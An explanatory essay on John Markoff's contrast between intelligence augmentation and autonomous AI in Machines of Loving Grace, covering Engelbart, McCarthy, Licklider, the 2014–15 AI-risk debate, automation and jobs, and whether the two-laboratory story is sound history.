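# Intelligence augmentation versus autonomous AI in the technology journalism of the 2010s

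## What do intelligence augmentation and autonomous AI mean, and who set them against each other?

Intelligence augmentation (IA) means using computers to extend what people can think and do, with people still doing the work and making the decisions. Autonomous AI means a machine carrying out a task and making the decisions involved without a person directing each step. Both ideas are about as old as interactive computing. John Markoff, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, set them against each other as the beliefs of two camps of engineers, first in newspaper essays and then in a book, *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in August 2015.

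The book came out during a public argument about whether AI would take people's jobs or cause worse harm. Markoff wanted readers to look at the people who build the machines. He said in NPR's *How Close Are We Really To A Robot-Run Society?* that engineers can design people into a system or out of it, and that they make this decision "sometimes knowingly and sometimes unknowingly".

### A route map and a driverless car

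A driver who follows directions on a phone has handed over only the task of finding a good route. The driver still steers, brakes and watches for cyclists, and can ignore the next suggested turn. In a driverless car, the passenger names a destination and the machine does the rest, including the small decisions that nobody could have foreseen when the trip began. "Autonomous" means that no person makes decisions along the way, although the machine still acts on an instruction about where to go.

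Markoff drew a similar contrast between two Google products. *The Transhuman Condition* (Markoff, 2015), an excerpt from his book printed in *Harper's* magazine, described the algorithm behind Google's search engine as perhaps the most powerful example of human augmentation in history. The algorithm pools millions of people's judgements about which web pages are valuable, and the searcher then chooses what to read. Markoff called Google's driverless car "a pure AI" because it replaces human agency with a machine.

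Augmentation tools and autonomous machines may share much of their technology. In the 1960s, engineers at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a think tank near Stanford University, built a wheeled robot named Shakey that could plan its own movements. Their method for finding the shortest path between two places, the A* algorithm, is still the best known, and Markoff traces the mapping software that helps today's drivers, in cars and on phones, back to the Shakey team's techniques. Whether a product counts as augmentation therefore depends on whether the person or the machine makes the decisions, rather than on the technology inside it.

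Even that can be hard to pin down. In *Our Masters, Slaves or Partners?*, a short essay for the website Edge, Markoff (2015) pointed to growing evidence that people who rely on satellite navigation get worse at remembering routes and reasoning about space. A driver who has lost these skills is still formally free to overrule the map, but may no longer know enough to judge when to do so.

Plenty of systems fall somewhere between the map and the driverless car. Engineers call many of them *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must approve, correct or complete what the machine does. Google tried this with its early test cars. As Markoff told Todd Bishop of the technology site GeekWire in an on-stage interview in Seattle, the car drove itself until it met a situation it couldn't deal with, and then the person behind the wheel had to take over. Google lent the cars to employees for their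 commutes, and instruments in the cabins recorded a lot of distracted behaviour, including sleep. A sleeping person can't take the wheel in a quarter of a second. Google's engineers concluded that they couldn't solve this problem and switched to a small car with a top speed of 25 miles an hour and no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal.

Toyota took the opposite approach in 2015, putting $50 million into research at Stanford and MIT on a car that a person drives while the machine monitors and steps in after a mistake. Markoff described this to Bishop as also keeping the human in the loop. Strictly, the arrangement is different because the machine corrects the person, but the person still drives.

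### Engelbart and McCarthy

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer and former naval radar operator, set up a laboratory at SRI in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help small groups of people solve hard problems together. His team worked mostly on one large program, the oN-Line System (NLS), and the mouse began as an accessory to it. In 1968 the team demonstrated live videoconferencing, shared documents, word processing and linked text to more than 1,000 computer professionals in San Francisco. According to the Computer History Museum, the audience had never seen most of these before.

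Engelbart (1963) had already worked out the theory in *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect*. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it and solve it. The person might find a quicker or better solution, or solve a problem they previously could not. He treated the trained person, language, working methods and "artifacts" (physical aids of any kind, from pencils to computers) as a single system.

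Engelbart's main illustration was an imaginary typewriter with a stylus that a writer could sweep across a line in an old draft to make the machine retype it automatically. He was less interested in saving typing than in how a small change in a tool could alter a writer's whole way of working. If rearranging a draft took almost no effort, a writer could begin by putting down thoughts freely in any order, sort them out afterwards, and so attempt a more complicated argument than before.

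Engelbart expected a job such as writing a memo to break down into many smaller processes, and he allowed that artifacts would carry out some of these "without human intervention". He put these processes under what he called the executive capability, which covers planning, selecting and supervising. He listed habit, prejudice, intuition and rules of thumb among its origins, so he evidently had a person in mind. Augmentation can therefore contain any amount of automation so long as a human being runs the job, which is a more exact version of the distinction between the map and the driverless car.

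John McCarthy, a mathematician, gave artificial intelligence its name in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Stanford News (2011) recounts that he returned to Stanford in 1962 and served as director of its artificial intelligence laboratory, known as SAIL, from 1965 until 1980. He set out to build a thinking machine, and in his first request for Pentagon money he expected the job to take about a decade, as a December 2009 essay in The New York Times recalled. (Writers date the laboratory to 1962, 1963 or 1965. It grew out of a project that McCarthy started on his arrival in 1962, as Earnest (1995), in *SAIL Away*, explained, and so the choice depends on what one counts as the beginning.)

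*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) is based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described so precisely that a machine can simulate it. These founders of the field hoped to find out how to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

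The proposal covers what machines might be able to do but doesn't address who should be in charge once they can do it. Artificial intelligence as a research field is therefore not the same as autonomous AI, although Markoff often uses "AI" for both. A very sophisticated program can be part of a tool that leaves every decision to its user, while a thermostat, which has almost no intelligence, adjusts the heating all day without anyone's approval.

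People at the time noticed a gulf between the two projects. Marvin Minsky, one of McCarthy's co-authors on the proposal, saw Engelbart demonstrate his system at MIT and complained, in Markoff's account, that Engelbart was wasting research dollars on a glorified word processor. But it was largely Markoff who used the two laboratories to explain the whole of computing. In an essay for The New York Times (2011), he placed them on either side of Stanford, both financed by the Pentagon, one working to replace the human mind and the other to augment it. He called this "my dichotomy" to Bishop, but he credited the mathematician Norbert Wiener with identifying it first. Wiener saw at the start of the computer age that automation might remove drudgery and might also subjugate people.

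Markoff also described the division as continuing to the present. He wrote that Engelbart's camp became the field of human-computer interaction (HCI), whose researchers study how people use computers, that McCarthy's became the AI community, and that the two have hardly spoken to each other since. Historical records are needed to judge whether the laboratories were ever such clear opposites.

### The reporter

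Markoff grew up in Palo Alto, took degrees in sociology, and began writing about Silicon Valley in 1977. He joined the *New York Times* in March 1988 as its national computer writer and reported there until 2017, according to *John Markoff*, a biography from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI. For much of that time he covered personal computers, the Internet and computer security. He said in a 2016 Robohub interview, *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, that he turned to AI and robotics partly because he felt he had written the same security story too many times, and partly because those fields seemed to be making more progress. In 2010 he broke the news of Google's self-driving cars.

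Markoff was also on the *Times* team that won the 2013 Pulitzer Prize for Explanatory Reporting, for examining the business practices of Apple and other technology companies and how a changing global economy was affecting workers and consumers. This was close to his long-standing interest. In *Rise of the Robots*, an interview for Whitman College, his old college, he said he went into technology reporting with a social scientist's question, how a technology is going to affect society, and made a whole career out of it. That interest may help explain why he sorted computer systems by what happens to the people around them, while an engineer might have sorted them by how they work.

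### The argument of 2014 and 2015

The New York Times recalled in that 2009 essay that by the mid-1980s many scientists regarded McCarthy's effort as a failure. Thirty years later the mood was very different, mainly because of deep learning, a technique in which engineers train many-layered networks of simulated neurons on huge collections of examples. It had greatly improved machine vision and speech recognition. In 2012 Google researchers presented a vision system trained on 10 million images from YouTube videos, using 16,000 processors. Markoff reports that it learned to recognize cats and roughly doubled the accuracy of earlier systems at recognizing objects from a list of 20,000.

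The public met this progress mostly through talking assistants: Apple's Siri, Microsoft's Cortana and Amazon's Alexa. Markoff told Bishop that Microsoft's chatbot Xiaoice had 20 million users in China, and that a quarter of them had typed "I love you" to it at some point, which unsettled even its designers. Google's test cars had driven more than a million miles and been in about 14 accidents, all of which Markoff blamed on human drivers.

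Alarm grew alongside the products. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about an intellect that far exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field and why its makers might be unable to control it. That October, at an MIT symposium, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, said that artificially intelligent machines could be the "biggest existential threat" to mankind. The headline of Kedmey (2014), *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, came from the same appearance. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, wrote in a question-and-answer session on Reddit that he too was concerned about superintelligence.

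The physicist Stephen Hawking had gone further in December 2014, when he told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he gave the warning when asked about a new version of that system, which used a basic form of AI. His warning was consistent with his use of the system, because the software helped him form sentences but left him to decide what to say, whereas the AI he feared would not need a person.

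Hawking feared that an AI, once built, would no longer need its makers and would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate", as RNZ's *AI could be a 'threat to mankind'* (2014) quotes him. This idea underlies the *singularity*, a predicted point after which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee the effect on human affairs. The singularity is an event, unlike superintelligence, which is a kind of mind, but people who expect one usually expect the other. The predicted date has tended to slip. Boing Boing's *Artificial Intelligence, considered* (2015), a notice of Markoff's book, observed that the singularity is generally ten to twenty years away and that its date had now moved out to 2045.

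None of these predictions fits neatly into Markoff's division. Musk and Hawking worried about how capable machines might become, while Markoff asked who makes the decisions, a question that arises even with machines of little intelligence. A driverless car is autonomous but far from superintelligent, and one can at least imagine a superintelligence that only answers questions. Markoff doubted the more dramatic forecasts, but he thought that growing machine autonomy, at work and in weapons, deserved attention anyway.

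In 2015 the obvious example of autonomous AI was a self-driving car. A decade later it is more likely to be an *AI agent*, a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps, using software tools and acting on the results. For a trip to Lisbon, a search engine returns pages about flights, while an agent can compare the flights, buy a ticket and book another if the airline cancels the flight.

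Markoff was writing about the two laboratories nearly fifty years later, and he may have made their history neater than it was. It is also unclear how many other journalists of the 2010s shared his view of computing, and whether his reasons for doubting those who predicted superintelligence still hold given what machines have done since. If those predictions were right about the danger, it matters whether engineers could avoid it by building AI only as a tool that advises people. Agents raise doubts about the division itself, since the same product may help its user in the morning and do the user's job by the afternoon. Markoff also placed his hopes in designers, which assumes that a designer's choice to keep people in a system can last once customers and employers have a say.

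## What does Machines of Loving Grace argue?

Markoff argues that the communities descended from the two Stanford laboratories differ in their ethics as well as their techniques, and that machines have become capable enough for this difference to matter outside the laboratory. He concludes that engineers must therefore decide whether the machines they design will have a place for people.

### From two laboratories to a designer's choice

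The founders' goals matter more to this argument than their results. In the *Harper's* excerpt, Markoff writes that Engelbart's research led directly to the personal computer and the Internet, while McCarthy's laboratory produced no single dramatic breakthrough. AI began to work decades later, mainly because sensors, processors and storage became cheaper and the field moved from symbolic logic (programs that reason with explicit rules) to statistical methods that learn from data. This delay helps explain how most AI researchers could ignore the ethical question for so long, since they had little reason to ask whether machines should replace workers before they could build machines that did.

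HCI researchers have mostly kept Engelbart's premise that computers should assist people. AI researchers, in Markoff's account, have mostly not concerned themselves with preserving a role for individual humans in the systems they create. That is indifference, which is different from wanting people gone. One engineer who was building a new generation of robots told him that you can't think about the effect of automation on people, and just have to do your best for humanity as a whole. Others had picked up their ambitions at the cinema. As Markoff told Van Nuys, in *The Social and Psychological Impact of AI and Robotics*, an interview for the podcast Shrink Rap Radio, he kept meeting people who had gone into AI because they saw *2001: A Space Odyssey* and wanted to build HAL, the spaceship's computer. (HAL kills most of the crew.)

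Markoff himself weakened this part of the argument in a 2016 interview with Robohub, when he guessed that half of the AI field felt strongly about using AI technologies to augment people and keep them in the loop. If he was right, we can't infer much about people's ethics from the fact that they work in AI. The disagreement over values would still be real, but it would exist within the AI community as well as between AI and HCI.

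The last step in Markoff's argument is that people will design the future economy, and that nothing about it is inevitable. In *The Future of Work*, an essay for *Pacific Standard*, he set out two incompatible forecasts. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, thought that machines might be able to do virtually all human labour within three decades, while the International Federation of Robotics expected manufacturing robots to create a great many jobs. Markoff didn't choose between them, and held that people would shape the outcome whichever forecast was closer. He drew on the economist Thorstein Veblen, who had argued about a century earlier that political power would flow to engineers because industry depended on what they knew. Markoff thought Veblen may have had the timing wrong but could still turn out to be right about the people who write software and build robots.

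As an example of a designer making the choice, Markoff told PBS News Hour about Momentum Machines, a San Francisco startup that was building a machine to make hamburgers. The machine would replace the fry cook, and customers would order by smartphone, so the restaurant might have needed no staff. The founder planned to keep a human "concierge" to oversee things, but he recognized that this wouldn't be a great job, so he proposed to help the people who took it get an education and move on after two years. The example is less reassuring than Markoff seems to have intended, because the founder designed a person into a role that he thought nobody should want for long.

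At the end of the *Harper's* excerpt, Markoff also acknowledges that the companies paying the designers make decisions about technology largely on the basis of profitability and efficiency. He writes that it would be "truly remarkable" for a Silicon Valley company to reject a profitable technology on ethical grounds. He calls for a new moral calculus but doesn't work one out in the excerpt.

Readers disagreed about whether Markoff had taken a side. Metro Silicon Valley's *Man and Machine* concluded that he hadn't, and that he wanted the two camps to stop arguing and work together. Robohub's *New book by John Markoff explores common ground between humans and robots* (2015), by the robotics writer Frank Tobe, took him to prefer augmentation. Tobe's reading fits better with what Markoff told Bishop, which was that the answer lay in using AI technology for humans instead of using it to replace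 them. The two camps would then be working together, but the AI camp's techniques would serve the purpose set by Engelbart's camp.

### Markoff's paradox

A designer who chooses augmentation may still put people out of work. Markoff called this the paradox of his subject, because the same technology that extends a person's abilities can also make that person, or a colleague, unnecessary. He explained in Synced's *Interview with John Markoff* that if you augment the power of a human, you also need fewer humans. He told several interviewers that this was the puzzle he had tried to work out in the book, and he told Van Nuys that he didn't claim to have an answer.

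Markoff returned most often to the example of e-discovery software, which he had reported on in 2010 and 2011. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search enormous numbers of documents for those relevant to the case. Law firms had paid paralegals about $35 an hour for this work and attorneys as much as $400. Markoff told Whitman College that programs were displacing both because the programs could read documents demonstrably better.

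To illustrate the paradox, suppose a firm employs five paralegals, who each read 400 documents in an eight-hour day at $35 an hour. Together they read 2,000 documents a day, at a wage cost of 70 cents each. The firm then buys software that finds the likely documents and leaves the doubtful ones for a person to judge. One paralegal can now handle all 2,000 in a day, and the wage cost falls to 14 cents a document.

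Whether the other four keep their jobs depends on how much reading the firm's clients want, which the software alone does not determine. If clients still want 2,000 documents a day, all four lose their jobs. If the lower price leads clients to order twice as much, the firm needs two paralegals. It needs all five only if demand rises fivefold, to 10,000 documents a day. More generally, employment changes by the growth in demand divided by the growth in output per worker.

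The technology plainly augments the paralegal who stays, since she does more and makes the difficult judgements, but it replaces the four who leave, even though no machine does their whole job. Both descriptions can be true because "augmentation" describes what a tool does for its user and "replacement" describes what happens to a workforce. But this is a serious problem for anyone who hoped that choosing augmentation would protect jobs, and Markoff sometimes wrote as if it would. In *Machines of Loving Grace. Interview with John Markoff* (Zicari, 2016), he said that human-centred design minimizes the risk of people being excluded from their own future, but his own paradox implies that this claim is incomplete.

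In banking, demand preserved some jobs but not others. Markoff told Van Nuys that the number of human tellers in the United States had stayed flat despite cash machines, because cheap computing and telecommunications had let banks open branches on every corner. But he said the people behind the counter who used to move cheques around had vanished, as if a neutron bomb had gone off.

The effect of automation on workers also depends on how many different tasks they do. Markoff described to Synced a study that divided a lawyer's work into about twelve tasks, including counselling clients, going to trial and convincing juries. AI had affected only one of them, reading documents. He called this task automation rather than job automation, and it was one reason he had become less worried about mass unemployment. The distinction is useful, but it is less reassuring for people hired only to read documents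 than for lawyers, because automating that task leaves them with no work.

Engelbart's side of computing had the same effect long before e-discovery. Van Nuys, a retired psychology professor, recalled in that interview that the computer had replaced his university's secretaries and "empowered" him to do his own typing and publishing, which left him less time for his students. Markoff (2024) again made the general point in *Two computer scientists, two visions*, an essay for a management magazine, writing that IA also "foretells a world in which fewer humans are necessary".

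### People who crossed the line

Markoff first planned to write about just two people, one for AI and one for IA. He told Van Nuys that, fairly far into the project, one of them refused to cooperate, so he organized the book around the two ideas and included many more people. He was especially interested in people who had moved from AI to IA.

One of the earliest was Bill Duvall, the son of a physicist at SRI. Duvall took all the programming courses Berkeley offered, dropped out after two years and joined the team building the robot Shakey. According to the *Harper's* excerpt, the robot disappointed him. Shakey operated in a large room with some boxes to push. It stood motionless for minutes while it computed its next move, and it often broke down or ran out of battery soon after it started. Duvall moved to Engelbart's group, which was working down the hall. On the evening of October 29,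 1969, he linked Engelbart's system to a computer in Los Angeles over a leased telephone line, the first connection between two computers on the network that became the Internet.

Terry Winograd changed his mind for more philosophical reasons. As a graduate student at MIT in the 1960s, he set out to build a program that could converse with people. In the 1980s he attended seminars at Berkeley with the philosophers Hubert Dreyfus and John Searle, who persuaded him that there were limits to what intelligent machines could do. Partly for that reason, he left AI for HCI. He also helped to found Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an organization that wanted people to keep making the ethical judgements in weapons systems. A decade later he was Larry Page's faculty adviser and counselled him to work on web search instead of more far-fetched technologies. Page went on to co-found Google,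 so in Markoff's telling, Winograd helped to start what became one of the most important AI companies after he had given up on AI himself.

Tom Gruber and Adam Cheyer, two of Siri's creators, never left AI. They are Markoff's best evidence that the two traditions can be combined in one product. Cheyer had been chief architect of CALO, an SRI project that grew out of a Pentagon request for a "personalized assistant that learns", as Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple* (2010) recounts. Both men had been impressed by *Knowledge Navigator*, an Apple film of the 1980s in which a software assistant helps an absent-minded professor through his day. Markoff met Gruber in 2008 and, in a tribute printed in *About Tom Gruber*, on Gruber's website, recalls being struck that an AI researcher had such a close connection to Engelbart's work. Markoff described the pair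 to Synced as deeply schooled AI researchers who wanted to use their techniques to do "Engelbart style things".

He put engineers such as Marc Raibert and Andy Rubin on the other side. Raibert's company, Boston Dynamics, built a four-legged robot that could climb steps. Rubin, who bought robot companies for Google, imagined a Google car driving up to a customer's house, where a robot would hop off the back bumper and run a package to the door.

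These lives make the argument easy to follow, but they support it unevenly. Duvall seems to have left Shakey largely because it didn't work, and according to the excerpt, AI disappointed many brilliant engineers of the 1970s and 1980s in much the same way. Winograd left partly because he had come to doubt what machines could ever do. Neither reason requires believing that it is wrong to replace people. If engineers turned to augmentation because AI was failing, AI's later success removed one of their reasons. Gruber and Cheyer support the argument better because they had working AI techniques and chose to use them to help a user.

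### How the book sorts products

Markoff treats Google's search engine as the leading example of intelligence augmentation. Its original algorithm, PageRank, depends on other people's judgements, and he reports that some critics accused Google of siphoning off the intellectual labour of vast numbers of people who didn't know they were contributing. He describes the result as an unstated social contract, under which Google organizes human knowledge, returns it in searchable form and keeps the right to make money from it.

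He thought that Google had "yo-yoed" between the two approaches ever since. He classed Google Glass, spectacles with a small display that Google intended as a "reality-augmentation system", as augmentation, though it failed. He called the driverless car "pure AI". Elsewhere he counted surgical robots as augmentation, because a human surgeon operates them throughout and they let the surgeon see inside the body in new ways.

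Machines of Loving Grace also classes Siri as augmentation. In a passage that Robohub quotes, Markoff contrasts Siri with a search engine, calling it "an intelligent agent in the form of a virtual assistant", and says that by backing it Steve Jobs had sided emphatically with augmentation and partnership. The classification therefore can't rest on Siri working like a search engine, or on its ancestry, since the excerpt calls it a distant descendant of Shakey, whose builders had begun to work on speech control towards the end of the project.

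The idea of partnership came from Alan Kay, a pioneer of the personal computer. Kay had pointed Markoff to Hegel's argument that owning a slave dehumanizes the master too, and had told him that engineers could design machines to be our slaves, our masters or, ideally, our partners. Markoff thought Siri behaved like a partner. His judgement is about the relationship between a person and a machine, and doesn't specify how much the machine does on its own.

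When Siri first came out as an app in 2010, it drew on 42 web services to put together a single answer, according to HuffPost, and it could buy tickets, reserve a table and summon a taxi without the user opening another app. The Computer History Museum says the founders envisioned a general-purpose "do" engine, of which Apple built only a part. The original Siri was supposed to do much of the work of comparing restaurants, which a search engine leaves to the user, and then make the booking. Winarsky, who helped plan Siri at SRI, told Xconomy that Engelbart had been talking about a different kind of augmentation. He said much of the newer work automated processes Engelbart had never conceived of, but he thought the overall theme was the same.

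Markoff seems to have applied different tests to different products. He classed Siri by what its designers wanted it to be for its user and the driverless car by who makes the decisions, and he discussed e-discovery software mainly in terms of who loses work. Applying the tests differently would change the labels. A driverless car could count as augmentation, because it considerably extends what people who can't see well enough to drive can do. Judged by its effect on jobs, the technology behind Siri would count as autonomous AI, because Markoff expected talking machines to take over a lot of telephone work, including sales and technical support. He told Bishop that this was one of the areas where they would enter the economy first.

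### What the split runs together

Markoff conceded to Synced that AI and IA are "not like black and white ideas", though he still thought the contrast was a good way to view the problem. The interview shows how loosely the labels can be applied. Markoff offered Siri as "a great IA model", and Synced's summary then gave the self-driving car as a good IA model.

The split between AI and IA combines three questions: what the designer is trying to achieve, who makes the decisions when the system is running, and what happens to people's jobs. The answers often agree, as they do for a driverless taxi, which is probably why combining the questions feels natural. But the answers can also disagree, so a spectrum with AI at one end and IA at the other wouldn't solve the problem, because some products don't fit on a single line.

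Markoff visited a warehouse in upstate New York. In half of the building, people drove forklifts and pallet jacks and got instructions through headsets, in any of five languages, about which cases to fetch. He told NPR that a central computer controlled these workers. In the other half, small carts raced along the aisles and no people worked. The headset system is presumably meant to make workers faster and more accurate, which is augmentation of a kind, and they keep their jobs at least until the company extends the automation. But the computer makes nearly all the decisions, whereas Engelbart wanted the machine to handle small processes and a person to do the planning.

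The designers of the headset system kept humans in, if employment is the only measure. But software directs the work, and an audience member at Markoff's Seattle talk with Bishop said of such work that we have become the robots. Markoff admitted that he could see that dark vision too.

Who decides can be a complicated question even when nobody's job is at stake. Markoff told Van Nuys about an anti-ship missile the United States was developing, with a range of five or six hundred miles. A person picks the target before launch, but the missile flies the last 300 miles without human contact, and its software locates the chosen ship in the enemy fleet. The military calls this semi-autonomous, and Markoff called it a slippery slope. A Predator drone, by contrast, has no pilot on board, but a single mission may involve as many as 170 people, including lawyers who oversee decisions to kill. Saying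 that a human is in the loop therefore isn't very informative without knowing which decisions the person makes and how long before the machine acts.

Markoff cited to Zicari the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, who argues against autonomous systems because removing the person risks abdicating ethical responsibility for what the system does. This concern is separate from employment. Shneiderman's objection would apply to a firm that kept every worker but let software give the orders, while someone worried about unemployment would object to a firm that replaced every worker with a machine controlled by one accountable person.

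Jobs also depend on more than a product's design. Markoff told Synced that many well-paid but repetitive office jobs had gone to ordinary software that just connects things, which he wouldn't call AI. He also came to think that the age of the population mattered more than most people realized. He told PBS News Hour that China's workforce would shrink as its population aged, and that robots might come just in time. The same robot could put someone out of work in one country and fill a vacancy in another.

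Markoff's hopes for robots that care for the elderly show how much the answers can differ. He told Van Nuys that such a machine was meant to let people live independently for longer. Its most ambitious task would be helping someone take a shower, which he thought was more than a decade away. The old person could still decide when to wash, but the robot would take over work that now often falls to a low-paid carer, so by the test of jobs it is a replacement. Markoff knew that some people found the idea inhumane. He had lost both his parents by then, and he was watching his wife look after her 94-year-old father, who had Parkinson's disease. He thought it would be wonderful if a machine could let her stay in contact with her father without being responsible for his care in the way she was.

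## Is the story of two rival laboratories good history?

The story of two rival laboratories is only partly good history. AI and HCI grew into separate communities, but their founders' papers don't fit the division that Markoff drew. Engelbart described his own work as part of a centuries-old development of "artificial intelligence", and McCarthy spent years trying to give ordinary people access to computers. The official who directed Pentagon funding to both men thought that people and computers would work as partners for a while, and that machines might then do most of the thinking.

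### What Engelbart proposed

*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, describes an imaginary architect designing a building on a steep hillside. He works at a screen three feet on a side, and a computer that Engelbart calls the "clerk" draws what he specifies, such as a six-inch slab floor and eight-foot concrete walls set into the hill. When he checks for glare, the clerk calculates that one window will reflect strongly onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Later it combines the daily routines of the future occupants to show where the building will be congested. The architect decides what to build, with the clerk doing much of the calculating and drawing.

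Engelbart thought that such a tool would change how people think as well as how fast they work. He couldn't easily test this because the equipment didn't exist yet, so he and his colleagues made an existing tool worse by fastening a pencil to a brick and writing with it. Their writing became slower and less precise, and when they hurried they had to make it larger. Engelbart suggested that a civilization with only brick pencils would have kept different records and discouraged many people from working out long arguments. The experiment confirmed that a clumsy tool makes writing laborious, but the effect on what people are able to think remained a conjecture, as Engelbart acknowledged.

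Engelbart used the phrase "augmenting human intellect", but people joked during the study that he was really after an "intelligence amplifier", a term he credited to W. Ross Ashby. Ashby was a British psychiatrist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Engelbart at first rejected the term because he hoped to match existing human intelligence better to the problems people face, not to make anyone cleverer.

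Engelbart changed his mind after asking where the intelligence in a computer system is located. A programmer can break an impressive program down into simple commands, an engineer can break those down into circuits, and a physicist can go further, but none of them will find a part that is intelligent. He concluded that intelligence comes from organization. A person with well-organized tools, language and methods can show more intelligence than the same person unaided. The person's native ability stays the same, and the amplified intelligence belongs to the person and these aids together.

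By 1968 Engelbart's staff called their group the AHI Center, which was supposed to "Augment Human Intelligence". *An Essay on Part of the AHI Program* (Rulifsin, 1968), a term project for a university psycholinguistics course, uses the name and also discusses "intellectual augmentation". "Intelligence augmentation" therefore seems to combine Engelbart's verb with a noun he accepted from Ashby after some hesitation.

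In his 1956 essay *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier*, Ashby treated solving a problem as selecting the right answer from a large number of possibilities, and he proposed a machine that could select better than its designer. He therefore meant something closer to autonomous AI than to the architect's clerk. The essay, with the term that Engelbart later adopted for his goal, appeared in *Automata Studies*, a collection edited by the mathematician Claude Shannon and McCarthy, the supposed head of the other camp.

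Engelbart didn't define his work against AI either. He wrote that people had in a very real sense been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries, by building tools and methods that extend their natural abilities. He cared more about the contrast with automation. Barnes (1997), in *Douglas Carl Engelbart*, describes his aim as a new category of computer applications for augmentation rather than automation.

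### Licklider's temporary partnership

The psychologist J.C.R. Licklider published the other founding text of the augmentation tradition, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), two years before Engelbart's report. He took the title from the relationship between the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can survive without the other. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between.

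His evidence that people needed this help was a study of himself. In 1957 he kept track of what he did during the hours he regarded as work. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He plotted graphs for hours, and their meaning was obvious as soon as he had finished. He took several more hours to convert six sets of measurements into a comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to learn what he wanted to know. He hoped he wasn't typical, but feared he was.

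Licklider also saw that keeping a person in a system might not do the person much good. In some large computer centres of his day, engineers had tried to automate everything, and human operators did the work that remained. He wrote that these operators "are there more to help than to be helped", and he refused to call this symbiosis. His description, written 55 years before Markoff's book, would fit the warehouse workers in that book who take their orders from a headset.

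Unlike Markoff, Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the human brain in most of what it does. To avoid an argument, he conceded the distant future to "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", and the word "other" suggests that he counted himself as one. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left 15 years to use it before then, though he said the 15 might be 10 or 500. He expected these to be the most creative and exciting years in human history. He thought people would supply the goals "at least in the early years".

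For Licklider, the choice between augmentation and autonomy depended on what machines could do at the time. He gave no reason why people should keep the work once machines were better at it. A person could hold this view and support both kinds of research, as Licklider soon did.

### McCarthy's plans for everybody else

In the 1950s most programmers handed over a box of punched cards and waited for an answer. McCarthy wanted to replace this with time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once as though each had it to themselves. This works because people are slow, so the computer can run other users' programs while one user reads the last result and decides what to do next.

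In a memo to the director of MIT's computing centre, dated January 1959, McCarthy estimated that programmers could get a program working in about a fifth of the time if they could test it while the details were still fresh in their minds. He also suggested using the machine for trial and error, with a person watching the results and adjusting the numbers, which is a modest version of what Engelbart's architect does.

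MIT proposed surveying its computer users about whether they wanted time-sharing. McCarthy recalled in *Reminiscences on the history of time sharing* (1983) that he thought this was like asking ditch diggers whether steam shovels were needed. Fernando Corbató and two colleagues built a system at MIT anyway and first demonstrated it in November 1961, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011). After moving to Stanford, McCarthy organized what he described as the first time-sharing system based on display screens. A colleague used it for computer-aided teaching until about 1970.

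Time-sharing alone is weak evidence that McCarthy wanted to augment people. AI researchers needed interactive computers to develop their own programs, and he had agreed to hand over an early MIT project to a colleague because AI was his main interest. His essay on home terminals is much better evidence because it is about what people outside AI research would do with a computer.

In a paper given at a Bordeaux conference in 1970, McCarthy (1972) proposed that every home have a keyboard and screen connected by telephone to a shared computer. The computer would hold all books, newspapers, catalogues and airline schedules, along with the user's own files. Publishing would become so cheap that a high school student who wrote well could compete with *The New Yorker*. Readers of a controversial article could check whether anyone had filed a reply. McCarthy worried about monopolies, and he wanted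 the services to "enhance the individuality" of their users.

McCarthy also imagined a program that would scan the sellers of sports cars, propose the best deal and perhaps negotiate with the sellers' programs. This would be a small autonomous AI working for an individual, inside a system meant to strengthen individuals. He listed it among the conveniences and evidently saw no conflict.

Three years later he asked the National Science Foundation for $622,709 to start building this. In *Research Aimed at Home Computer Terminal Systems*, McCarthy (1973) wrote that the common theme of his ideas was using technology to "enhance the capabilities of the individual" and to strengthen people in their dealings with institutions. He traced some of those ideas to *As We May Think*, a 1945 essay by the government scientist Vannevar Bush about a desk that would store and link a person's books and records.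 According to Rheingold (1985), Engelbart had found the same essay in a Red Cross library in the Philippines when he was 20, and it set the course of his career.

McCarthy's laboratory had already made a start. Martin Frost, a graduate student, had connected the Associated Press news wire to the computer so that readers could search for stories that mentioned, for instance, Nixon but not Vietnam. People used it about 1,000 times a month, half the time from elsewhere on the Pentagon's computer network. The proposal also discusses programs that users forget how to operate after a few months away. McCarthy compared these users to pilots who lose their qualification to fly on instruments. Any HCI researcher would recognize this problem, although McCarthy was running an AI laboratory.

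In *Home use of computers*, McCarthy (1987) admitted that his biggest error had been to expect people to subscribe to services on central machines, when they bought their own computers instead. He still preferred a terminal himself. So McCarthy wanted individuals to have the use of a computer, but the idea of owning a personal computer was not his.

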